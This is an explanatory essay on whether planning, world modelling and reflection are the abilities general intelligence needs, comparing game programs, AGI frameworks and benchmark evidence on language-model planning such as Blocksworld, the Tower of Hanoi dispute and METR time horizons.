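The most detailed modern proposal along these lines is *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Its design centres on a world model. One module proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the outcome, and another module scores that outcome. The system tries other sequences until it finds one that scores well. Reflection is the weakest part of the design. A "configurator" adjusts the other modules to suit the task, but judging what the system knows isn't its main function.

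The large overlap between these designs is only weak evidence that the trio is right, because Sloman explicitly compares his layers with Minsky's, and both started largely from how people think. Starting there is a risky way to decide what a machine needs, as Newell's list of the abilities involved in chess showed.

### What Go leaves out

A better argument for the trio starts from the game.

Planning was picked out, even though AlphaGo's tree search is a clear example of it, because the rules of Go settle much of what a planner usually has to work out. The rules give a list of legal moves, every move is the same size, and players take turns. Most plans have no such list. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of making a sandwich. That includes getting some bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which includes stepping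 over the cat and stopping if the cat suddenly gets up. The planner has to choose the steps as well as their order, and switch between levels of detail when something goes wrong. A Go program never has to do this, because it can always plan in single moves.

World modelling is the ability that Go most clearly fails to test. AlphaGo's designers gave it the rules, so it could always compute exactly what the board would look like after a move. It had to learn which positions were good, but not how moves change the board. Nobody can give a new employee the complete rules of an office, so the employee has to learn from experience what happens after a complaint to the boss.

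Go doesn't require a player to examine itself either. A person who is unsure about a contract can ask a lawyer, look something up or decline to sign, but a Go program has to choose every move without help. The result depends only on the moves, whether or not the program could judge how reliable they were. When KataGo was overconfident during the ring attacks, the only consequence was that it lost the game.

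The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, makes the omission sound larger still by pointing out that AlphaGo had no idea that it was playing a game, or that people or a real world existed. He repeats a remark that a cup of coffee supported Lee Sedol while 200 engineers supported AlphaGo, starting it, feeding it moves and placing its stones. Brooks would like programs that can look after themselves, and says that a robot vacuum cleaner does this a little when it finds its charger or asks for help when stuck. That's a fair description of what AlphaGo lacked, but it covers two abilities, since knowing that people exist is world modelling and noticing that you're stuck is closer to reflection.

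### Four systems compared

The table rates four systems on the three abilities. The ratings are judgements, and someone could reasonably move several of them up or down.

| System | Planning | World modelling | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Strong, but only in chess. It searched many moves ahead. | None of its own. Programmers supplied the rules. | A trace. It took extra time when its best move began to look worse. |
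| AlphaGo (2016) | Strong, but only in Go. It compared possible continuations. | Very little. It learned to judge positions, but people supplied the rules for how they change. | A trace. It searched for longer when its two ways of ranking moves disagreed. |
| MuZero (2019) | Strong, but only in games. It searched through its own predictions. | Real but narrow. It learned where moves lead, separately for each game. | Almost none. It had no task of judging how reliable its predictions were. |
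| Language-model agent (2026) | Broad but uneven. It can divide a long job into steps, but it can also order eggs for a café with no way to cook them. | Broad but patchy. It can predict outcomes in many settings, though it is hard to tell what it represents internally. | Partial. It can check its work and express doubt, but its doubts don't always match its errors. |

The two traces of reflection in the game programs technically meet the definition, because both programs monitored their own search and changed what they did as a result. But they could change only how long they searched. Neither could detect that it played a certain type of position badly and do something about it.

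These ratings depend little on playing strength. AlphaGo was a huge advance on earlier Go programs, but its ratings in the table are nearly the same as Deep Blue's. MuZero made a bigger change than AlphaGo by learning its own model. The language-model agent is easily the weakest player without tools, but it is the first of the four with something substantial in every column.

### Can a system have one without the others?

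Planning depends on a world model, and a formula makes the relationship clear. A planner looks for the sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ that maximises

V(M(s, a₁, …, aₙ))

where s is the present situation, M is the model that predicts where the actions lead, and V measures how good the outcome is. Planning is the search for the best sequence. Without M there would be nothing to search, although M can come from somebody else, as AlphaGo's did. Reflection isn't in the formula at all. It covers decisions such as how far to trust M and V, and when to stop searching.

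Everyday software shows that the three can come apart:

- A weather model predicts its environment but doesn't plan anything.
- A satnav plans a route on a map that somebody else made, and will confidently direct you over a bridge that closed last year.
- A spam filter that sends doubtful messages to a person assesses its own judgement and acts on the result, with no plan and hardly any model of the world.

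The boundary between world modelling and reflection is the least clear. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) remark that a system's knowledge of its own abilities could count as a special case of knowledge about the world. Kennedy, conversely, treats a failed prediction about the world as a matter for introspection, because the system has to assess whether its knowledge is good enough for the situation.

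Reflection still adds something, because knowing a fact about yourself is different from using it. Many people know that they always underestimate how long a job will take, yet don't allow more time for the next one. A language model could likewise describe the typical mistakes of language models correctly and still make them. A test of reflection therefore has to measure whether self-knowledge changes what the system does.

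### Does general intelligence need all three?

The philosopher Ned Block gave the most extreme example against this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation up to a certain length, say an hour. Whatever you type, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and replies with its next line. It could discuss holiday plans, predict what would happen if you dropped a vase and admit it was unsure of the date of a battle, but it would only be looking up replies. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the intelligence in its replies belonged to the people who wrote them.

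If the table could exist, no behaviour of limited length would strictly require any of the three abilities, but the table would be too large to exist. Suppose an hour's conversation comes to 6,000 characters, and each character involves about one bit of real choice, which is roughly Claude Shannon's estimate for English. There are then 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations, or about 10¹⁸⁰⁶, compared with 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions in Go. Any program that fits into a real computer has to produce most of its replies without looking them up in a table.

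So planning, world modelling and reflection can only be necessary in a practical sense, for systems that people could build. Block's machine still shows how a test can mislead. Nobody will build its full lookup table, but a model that has seen the answers to a planning test during training has a small part of such a table. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to keep test questions private.

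Animals provide a case against picking out reflection. In experiments published in 1997, Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson tested *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. From a platform, the spiders could see two routes, only one of which led to the prey. To reach either route, a spider first had to climb down to where the prey was out of sight. The spiders still tended to take the one that led to the prey. That looks a lot like planning with some sort of model, but there is little sign that the spiders assess their own knowledge.

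The spider shows that foresight doesn't need reflection, but general intelligence might still need it. A spider's tasks are much the same throughout its life, and evolution has already weeded out most of the bad ways to do them. Reflection is most useful on tasks that nothing has prepared you for, because your usual methods may not work and you need to notice when they don't.

Even there, reflection may not have to be inside the model. A company can have a second program check an agent's work, or require a person to approve large purchases. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, including its built-in tools. A system with a good checker might then pass a test of reflection that its language model would fail alone. Burnell and colleagues compare this with concluding that people become more intelligent when given a calculator. Counting the checker as part of the system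 seems acceptable if the two always come together, but not if the checker is an employee who has quietly been fixing the mistakes.

### Are the three enough?

An assistant could plan well, understand its surroundings and know its own limits, yet forget everything at the end of each day. If you taught it on Monday how your firm handles refunds, on Tuesday it would correctly recognise that it didn't know and make a sensible plan to find out, but it would have to learn it again.

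In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) questions whether a system that retains nothing new between sessions can count as generally intelligent. The case of Henry Molaison complicates the question. He lost the ability to form most new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, but two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, slightly higher than before the operation. It would be strange to say he had stopped being intelligent. However, he already had 27 years of learning to rely on, and he couldn't have trained for a new profession.

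If general intelligence means being able to *become* competent at a wide range of tasks, it includes lasting learning, because some competence takes weeks to build. The forgetful assistant would excel only at tasks it could master in a day, so the three abilities aren't enough by themselves. The omission is even more serious on Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires skill, because the three abilities don't include learning of any kind.

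Notes can make up for some of this. An agent can write down the refund procedure and read it every morning, and a language model can take in a very long record of earlier work before it starts. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. It says that long records are expensive, can overload the model's attention and don't scale to jobs that need weeks of accumulated context. That is probably right about skills that are hard to put into words, but written notes are fine for a refund procedure, and most offices rely on them too.

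Other abilities are missing besides memory. The *Unsolved research problems* post lists hierarchical planning, but also continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Its example for data efficiency is AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, which first imitated 971,000 human games (about 18.5 years of continuous play at ten minutes each) and then needed 60,000 years of self-play to reach the top level. A program like that could do well on planning and still be hopeless at learning anything new quickly.

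The same post states that language models had made no progress on any of the six problems. A commenter objected that they must generalise to some extent whenever they write a sensible sentence that wasn't in their training data. The claim looks much worse now that an ordinary language model has disproved the unit distance conjecture. But the list of problems could still be a good one even though the post judged progress on them badly.

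### Longer lists

Two recent frameworks are much more thorough than the trio of planning, world modelling and reflection. Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of ability tests. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

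Burnell and colleagues also arrive at ten "cognitive faculties", drawing on psychology and neuroscience more widely. They would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the share of people a system beats on each faculty rather than a single score.

The trio fares very differently in the two:

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
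|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1% of the total, as part of reasoning | One of six "executive functions", which direct thought and action toward a goal |
| World modelling | No single entry. Parts of it come under common sense, spatial memory and video | No single entry. Parts of it come under common-sense knowledge and problem solving |
| Reflection | No entry. The nearest is avoiding made-up facts, worth 4% | A full faculty, under the name metacognition |
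| Learning and lasting memory | 10% for storing new memories | Two full faculties |

With the weights Hendrycks and colleagues chose, a system that couldn't plan at all could still score 99%. Their example of a planning task is to plan a 14-day trip to three cities with limited flights and a friend to meet on certain days. GPT-5 got full marks for planning and GPT-4 got none. World models, which LeCun put at the centre of his design, are tested mainly by having the system judge whether a short video is physically plausible. This is one of five tasks that share 4% of the score. A few other questions test prediction, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete.

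Hendrycks and colleagues mainly add memory. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which they call perhaps the most significant bottleneck, so by this measure two years of rapid progress brought no improvement. Those scores are for older models, and today's agents, which often keep notes, might do better.

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a total score can hide such a gap, since a system with complete amnesia could still reach 90%. Reynolds criticises them for treating intelligence as a flat checklist, in which speed can make up for having no memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a geometric mean, which multiplies scores together instead of adding them, so one very low score pulls down the result. On the four parts of working memory, GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50. The ordinary average is 43.8, but the paper's version of the geometric mean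 is 1.9. That seems too harsh, since the zero was for remembering sounds, and a deaf person could score zero on that and still have a good memory. How much a gap matters depends on which ability is missing, so it can't be determined by an averaging formula alone.

The DeepMind framework gives more support for including reflection. Burnell and colleagues divide metacognition into knowing your own abilities and limits, monitoring how you are doing, and using both to change your approach. A model could describe its weaknesses perfectly and still fail to change its approach. They also separate learning something new from retaining it in memory.

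Burnell and colleagues do not list world modelling as a faculty because they judge what a system can do and deliberately ignore how it does it. Saying that a system has a world model is a claim about how it works, namely that a representation inside it produces its predictions. On their approach, a test can show that a system predicts well, but not that it has a world model. Planning has a milder form of this problem, because a system can produce a good plan by remembering a similar one.

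Neither team has shown that the ten abilities in its framework are the right ones. Burnell and colleagues call theirs a hypothesis and say researchers still need to find out how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks. They also report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When they published the framework in March 2026, Google DeepMind started a Kaggle competition to build the missing tests, as Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. So of the three abilities, reflection most obviously lacks good tests.

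Other lists reflect the interests of whoever wrote them. Brooks quotes one by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks AI needs more built-in structure. Marcus's list has ten items, including representations of objects, causality and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. Most are components of a world model, and none is about reflection. Brooks, who builds robots, would aim for the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He doesn't list planning, although six-year-olds need a fair amount of it for tasks such as getting dressed.

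The length of a list of required abilities can also affect forecasts, even when nothing in the world has changed. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, suggests asking people to forecast components such as world models, hierarchical planning and continual learning one at a time. Its author guesses that most people would then expect general AI to take longer. They probably would, partly because the chance of getting every component shrinks as the list grows. If each of three abilities independently has a 70% chance of arriving by some date, the chance of getting all three is 0.7³, or 34%. For ten abilities it is under 3%.

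The abilities are unlikely to be independent. The same general training that made language models better at planning trips also made them better at mathematics and at answering questions about falling bottles. If one cause drives all ten abilities, the chance of getting all of them could be close to 70%. A forecast built from components therefore also needs an estimate of how likely each ability is once the others have been achieved. Lasting memory may be the best candidate for an ability that doesn't improve with the rest, since its score stayed at zero from GPT-4 to GPT-5 while the total score doubled.

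## Planning: what it is and what the evidence shows

Game programs such as AlphaGo and Deep Blue clearly plan, but only within a single game. General intelligence also requires planning outside games, where nobody gives the system a list of legal moves.

To plan is to compare where several possible courses of action lead before choosing one. Someone who has to be at an airport by noon is planning if they compare the train with a taxi, realise that the Sunday train gets in too late, and book the taxi. Other processes can end in the same taxi:

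- Reacting means responding to the present situation without comparing possible futures. A traveller who sees a free taxi and jumps in is reacting.
- Recalling a stored plan means repeating a sequence that worked before. Someone who flies every Sunday may book the taxi out of habit.
- Producing text that looks like a plan takes only familiarity with how people write plans. "Allow plenty of time and check for delays" suits any journey, and nobody needs to think about this one to write it.

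An observer can often tell planning from habit by changing the situation. If roadworks close the airport road, a traveller acting from habit still calls a taxi, while one who plans looks for another way. The best check on a written plan is to carry it out, or to have a computer simulate each step. Neither check is perfect, because a system with enough stored plans will have one for roadworks too.

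Some researchers define planning more broadly. Fragkiadaki (2021), in the university lecture slides *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Prior Knowledge*, defines it as "any computational process that uses a model to create or improve a policy", where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Under this definition, planning can happen long before anyone acts. For example, if a homeowner works out in summer what to do if the boiler fails, writes it down, and follows the note in winter, the planning happened in summer.

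### How tree search chooses a move

Chess programs in the Deep Blue tradition tried to check every move, because a strong attack can start with a move that looks harmless. Plaat describes how Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, broke with this by sampling some continuations and deliberately skipping others. It worked much better in Go. AlphaGo Zero's version repeats four steps, 1,600 times per move during training:

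1. Select. Starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each point until it reaches a position it hasn't examined yet.
2. Expand. It adds that position to the tree, with an entry for each legal move.
3. Evaluate. The neural network gives each of those moves a probability, and estimates the result of the game from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).
4. Back up. The program goes back along the path it took. For each move on the path, it adds one to the number of visits and updates the average result. The sign of the result flips at every turn, because what is good for Black is bad for White.

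The original AlphaGo also played each new position out to the end with its fast, rough move picker, which took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. It then averaged the result of that game with the value network's estimate. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo won at least 95% of its games this way against versions that used only one of the two.

The score in the selection step is

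score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(a))

with these symbols:

- a is the move the program is considering.
- Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have gone through a so far, or zero if there are none.
- P(a) is the probability that the network gave a before any search.
- N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a.
- ΣN is the number of visits to all the moves from this position added together.
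- c is a constant that the designers choose. A larger c makes the search explore more.

Q favours moves that have done well. The rest of the formula favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. This part shrinks for a move each time the search tries it.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 16 visits, so √ΣN is 4. Move A has P = 0.6, Q = 0.50 and 15 visits, and its score is 0.50 + 0.6 × 4/16 = 0.65. Move B has P = 0.3, Q = 0.55 and a single visit, and its score is 0.55 + 0.3 × 4/2 = 1.15. The search explores B next, mainly because it knows so little about B. Now suppose that B's next two results are poor, 0.05 and then 0:

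| Total visits | A: average, visits | A's score | B: average, visits | B's score | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50, 15 | 0.65 | 0.55, 1 | 1.15 | B |
| 17 | 0.50, 15 | 0.65 | 0.30, 2 | 0.71 | B |
| 18 | 0.50, 15 | 0.66 | 0.20, 3 | 0.52 | A |

The search returns to A after just two bad results. If B had kept returning 0.55 and A's average hadn't changed, the search would have visited B nine times in a row before visiting A again. The remaining moves share a probability of 0.1, so none of them can score above 0.43 here, and the search doesn't visit them yet.

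When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the best average, because a high average over two or three visits may be luck. By concentrating its search, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov, according to Silver and colleagues.

### What tree search needs

The method needs an exact simulator, few legal actions and a clear score. Without a simulator, the program can't compute which position a move leads to, though it can sometimes learn one, as MuZero did.

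The number of actions matters because it determines how fast the search tree grows. With 250 legal moves per turn, there are 62,500 ways to play the next two moves, and 1,600 simulations could cover under 3% of them. Go is already near the limit of what this kind of search can handle, and AlphaGo Zero manages only because its network gives most moves a low probability, so the search mostly skips them.

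A clear score lets the program compare the outcomes of different sequences of moves. Go has such a score, but a couple choosing between a cheap two-week camping trip and an expensive weekend in Rome would first have to agree on how to score a holiday.

Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, uses the example of leaving a building when the fire alarm goes off. A person thinks of the door, the hall and the stairs. A robot that plans one movement at a time might spend enormous effort on whether to start with its left or right foot, which hardly matters. It would also have to predict what it would see many steps ahead, and in 2018 programs had trouble predicting more than a few frames of video.

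Stein and colleagues made the problem more like a board game. Their simulated robot had to reach a point about 100 metres away in a university building it had never seen. Each boundary between explored and unexplored space counted as one action with two possible outcomes: either the goal lay that way, or the robot had to try elsewhere. The robot learned to estimate the chance of each outcome, then ran a tree search over these few large actions. A simpler robot, which assumed all unexplored space was empty, kept entering offices and having to come back out. The new one mostly avoided them and arrived much sooner.

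This suggests that tree search can work well outside games once someone has described the problem in the right terms. But the researchers invented those terms, and Stein admits they would be useless for washing the dishes.

### Does planning need an explicit search?

Strong chess doesn't require searching during a game. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million online games and had the chess program Stockfish rate every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion ratings. They trained a neural network to predict these ratings. To play, the network rates each legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without looking at the moves that could follow.

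The network reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level on the chess site Lichess, in fast games against people there. Memory can't explain this, since almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in training. Its rating against other programs was much lower, at 2299, perhaps partly because programs exploit tactical mistakes more harshly and don't resign when losing.

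Adding a search still makes a large difference to the same network. Ruoss and colleagues tested this for two chess programs, and Silver and colleagues did so for AlphaGo Zero:

| Program | Best rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go, on a separate scale) | 3,055 | 5,185 |

A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time, and the chess gaps here are more than 400 points.

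Ruoss and colleagues' network also depends heavily on earlier search. Stockfish looked ahead to produce the ratings that the network learned to approximate, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor. On Fragkiadaki's broader definition, this was planning, but Stockfish did it before the network played. Playing well at a game that seems to demand planning is therefore poor evidence that the player is planning during the game.

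A network could also look ahead internally, in the course of a single calculation. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero, with its tree search switched off. They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version of it didn't. In each one, the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player follows up. The network keeps separate internal numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers could check whether it represented the follow-up before choosing the first move. They found several signs that it did:

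- They replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this to the square where the follow-up would land typically cut the odds of the right first move as much as a fall from 50% to 13% would. Most other squares mattered far less.
- One component often carries information from the follow-up's landing square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of that kind, did serious damage in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
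- A simple program that read the network's internal numbers could name the follow-up's landing square 92% of the time. On an untrained copy of the network it managed 15%.

The second and third findings would be weaker evidence without the first, since a network can contain information it never uses. Showing that the move changes when the numbers are changed is much better evidence that the look-ahead affects the choice.

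Planning requires comparing different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues didn't test. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. In 609 puzzles with two good continuations, disturbing the squares involved in one continuation often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh in a line, counting both players' moves, though the seventh was faint. This is real planning, though shallow, and nobody programmed it in. But the puzzles were unusually tactical, so the network may rely on simpler judgement most of the time.

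Language models show something similar on a small scale. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green".

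So a model that produces one word at a time can still choose a later word in advance, and can consider more than one candidate for it. This answers the common objection that such a model can't plan because it only predicts the next word. It doesn't show much about long plans, because a line of verse is only a few words long and a bad rhyme has no practical consequences.

### Blocksworld, plain and disguised

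Most tests of planning check the plans a model writes, not what happens inside it. The best-known task is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand has to rearrange stacks of blocks. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists the hand's four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, and unstack it. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can't take a block that has something on top of it. If A is on B and the goal is B on A, a valid plan is to unstack A, put it down, pick up B and stack it on A.

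PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, made this a standard test for language models. It includes a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which changes the words, so that picking up becomes "attack" and unstacking becomes "feast", but keeps the structure of the problem exactly the same. The new words don't affect a conventional planning program, which uses only the structure. A language model that relies on having read about blocks should do much worse. People would find the disguise confusing too, so a somewhat lower score doesn't prove that a model can't plan, but a drop to near zero suggests that it was mostly recalling what it had read.

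GPT-4's performance did collapse in 2023. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and have since extended it to newer models. PlanBench's ordinary Blocksworld problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps, while theirs have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

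| System | Test | Ordinary Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023, history) | PlanBench | About a third | Under 5% |
| o1-preview (2024, history) | PlanBench | 98% | 53% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Harder test | 21 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Harder test | 34 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | Harder test | 29 of 45 | 29 of 45 |

Small differences here mean little. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved more of the disguised problems (39) than of the ordinary ones (35).

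Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems in the harder test, which covered eight types of problem, and 231 when the words were disguised. Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none. Language models can now plan in problems like these, though many researchers argued in 2023 that they couldn't plan.

Some of this success may still be recall, because Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld through the disguise. But Corrêa and colleagues also looked at four types of problem that it never recognised, and it solved only 4, 1, 1 and 1 fewer of these when they were disguised. So recognising the puzzle can't explain most of its success.

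Blocksworld also has a simple solution method, which Gemini often used. It puts every block on the table, then builds the stacks from the bottom up. This always works and takes at most four actions per block, so a model that knows the method has few alternatives to compare. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) notes that models have produced valid plans for as many as 477 blocks. Keeping track of that many blocks is impressive, but it doesn't necessarily involve much choice between alternatives. The shortest plan is far harder to find, and Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage in finding it.

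Conventional planners are also much cheaper to run, because they use one processor core and often finish within seconds, whereas language models need large clusters of specialised chips. However, someone has to write the problem in a formal language before a conventional planner can start, and a language model can do that too.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which argued that models trained to reason at length had a basic limit. They tested the models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a pile of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

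The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles got larger. Shortly before that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11.

Alex Lawsen, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later described the paper as a joke, but it made some serious points. The larger river-crossing puzzles that the models failed had no solution. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, or 32,767 for 15 disks, and the models could not write out that many within their output limit. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program to print the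 moves, they could write one.

The limit on output length explains why the models failed on the largest puzzles, but not why they began failing on smaller ones. The models could write about 64,000 tokens (word fragments). At ten tokens per move, that is enough for a puzzle with 12 disks, but accuracy was already falling sharply at around eight disks, a puzzle that takes 255 moves.

Occasional slips could account for some of this. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently, its chance of a perfect answer is 0.999 to the power of the number of moves. That gives 88% for 7 disks, 36% for 10 and practically nothing for 15. The chance falls so steeply that the model appears to lose the ability suddenly, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same.

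*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests with these problems in mind. When given only solvable river-crossing puzzles, the models easily handled more than 100 pairs of travellers. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they could give their moves in stages.

Apple's researchers found a real weakness, but it was mostly in carrying out long procedures accurately. The clearest sign that the test was measuring something other than planning is that the models still failed when they were given the correct procedure, which removed the need to plan. Later models are also much better at writing long plans. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, GPT-5 wrote a correct plan of 1,729 steps.

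### Longer work

Puzzles have exact rules, like Go, so success at them leaves open whether a model can plan ordinary work. METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure how models cope with longer jobs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of this form to the results:

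chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With h at 60 minutes and k at 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Those numbers are close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in early 2025.

Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours in August 2025, and in February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached more than ten. That estimate had a very wide margin of error because METR had few tasks that long. Newer models have reached longer time horizons.

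METR's time horizon reflects everything a task needs, including knowledge, coding skill and recovery from mistakes, so a ten-hour horizon does not show that an agent can plan ten hours ahead. Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that METR's data fit quite well with a very simple model, in which an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount. In this model, an agent can double its time horizon by making half as many fatal mistakes per minute, without planning any further ahead.

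*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) comes closer to testing planning by taking the coding away. It gives models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data to train a language model on. The model under test decides which experiment to run, reads the results and decides what to try next. A second model, the same one in every run, writes the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip.

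Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each as the standard. Their main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed for a given score / computing time the model needed for it

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4's had been 0.03. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

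The quality of the models' final results, relative to the experts', has improved more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period with no sign of acceleration. So the recent jump is mostly in how quickly models reach a good result, and less in how good the result is. Better planning should still produce this pattern, since a good planner wastes fewer experiments.

Opus 5.5 may also be using methods from its training data. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submissions that models had chosen as final. Most either followed a known recipe or combined published methods. None contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the human submissions. Choosing well among known methods under a tight budget is a large part of real research, and it requires judging what each experiment will reveal.

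The problems are tidier than most research because the model can get a reliable score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. The experts had the score, so the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage. Even so, one would expect a drop if planning gets harder without a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn give their problems an average of 7.5 on METR's 16-point scale of how messy a task is, compared with about 3.7 for METR's original tasks.

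### Which failures are failures of planning?

One way to find out why a system failed is to remove a suspected obstacle and see whether the failure goes away. If a model can't list 32,767 moves but can write a program that prints them, the length of the answer was the obstacle. If an agent does better once it can keep notes, limited memory was part of the problem.

Ruoss and colleagues' chess network has a memory problem that looks like bad planning. In a completely winning position, it sometimes plays aimlessly instead of finishing the game. It rates several moves as equally certain to win and has no record of the line it was following on the previous turn, so it may start one checkmate and then switch to another. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the winning moves. A person who couldn't remember what they had been planning on the previous turn might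 play just as aimlessly, however well they could plan.

The effect of adding a tool is harder to interpret. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a system in which language models turn a problem into a formal description and a conventional planner solves it. On four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-5.4 scored 100% on three and above 90% on the other with this system, much better than it did alone. Because the planner did the searching, GPT-5.4 evidently understood the problems but had been failing at the search, which is part of planning. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% with or without the planner.

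Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures may have different causes in different types of puzzle. In one set from Corrêa and colleagues' test, a lift has to deliver passengers to their floors. A planner can carry them one at a time with almost no search, and the conventional planners solved all 45 problems. Gemini solved 36, and its nine failures probably came from losing track or running out of room in a long answer. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, a careless push can leave a box stuck against a wall for good. Gemini solved 15 of those problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Poor look-ahead is a more likely cause of Gemini's failures here.

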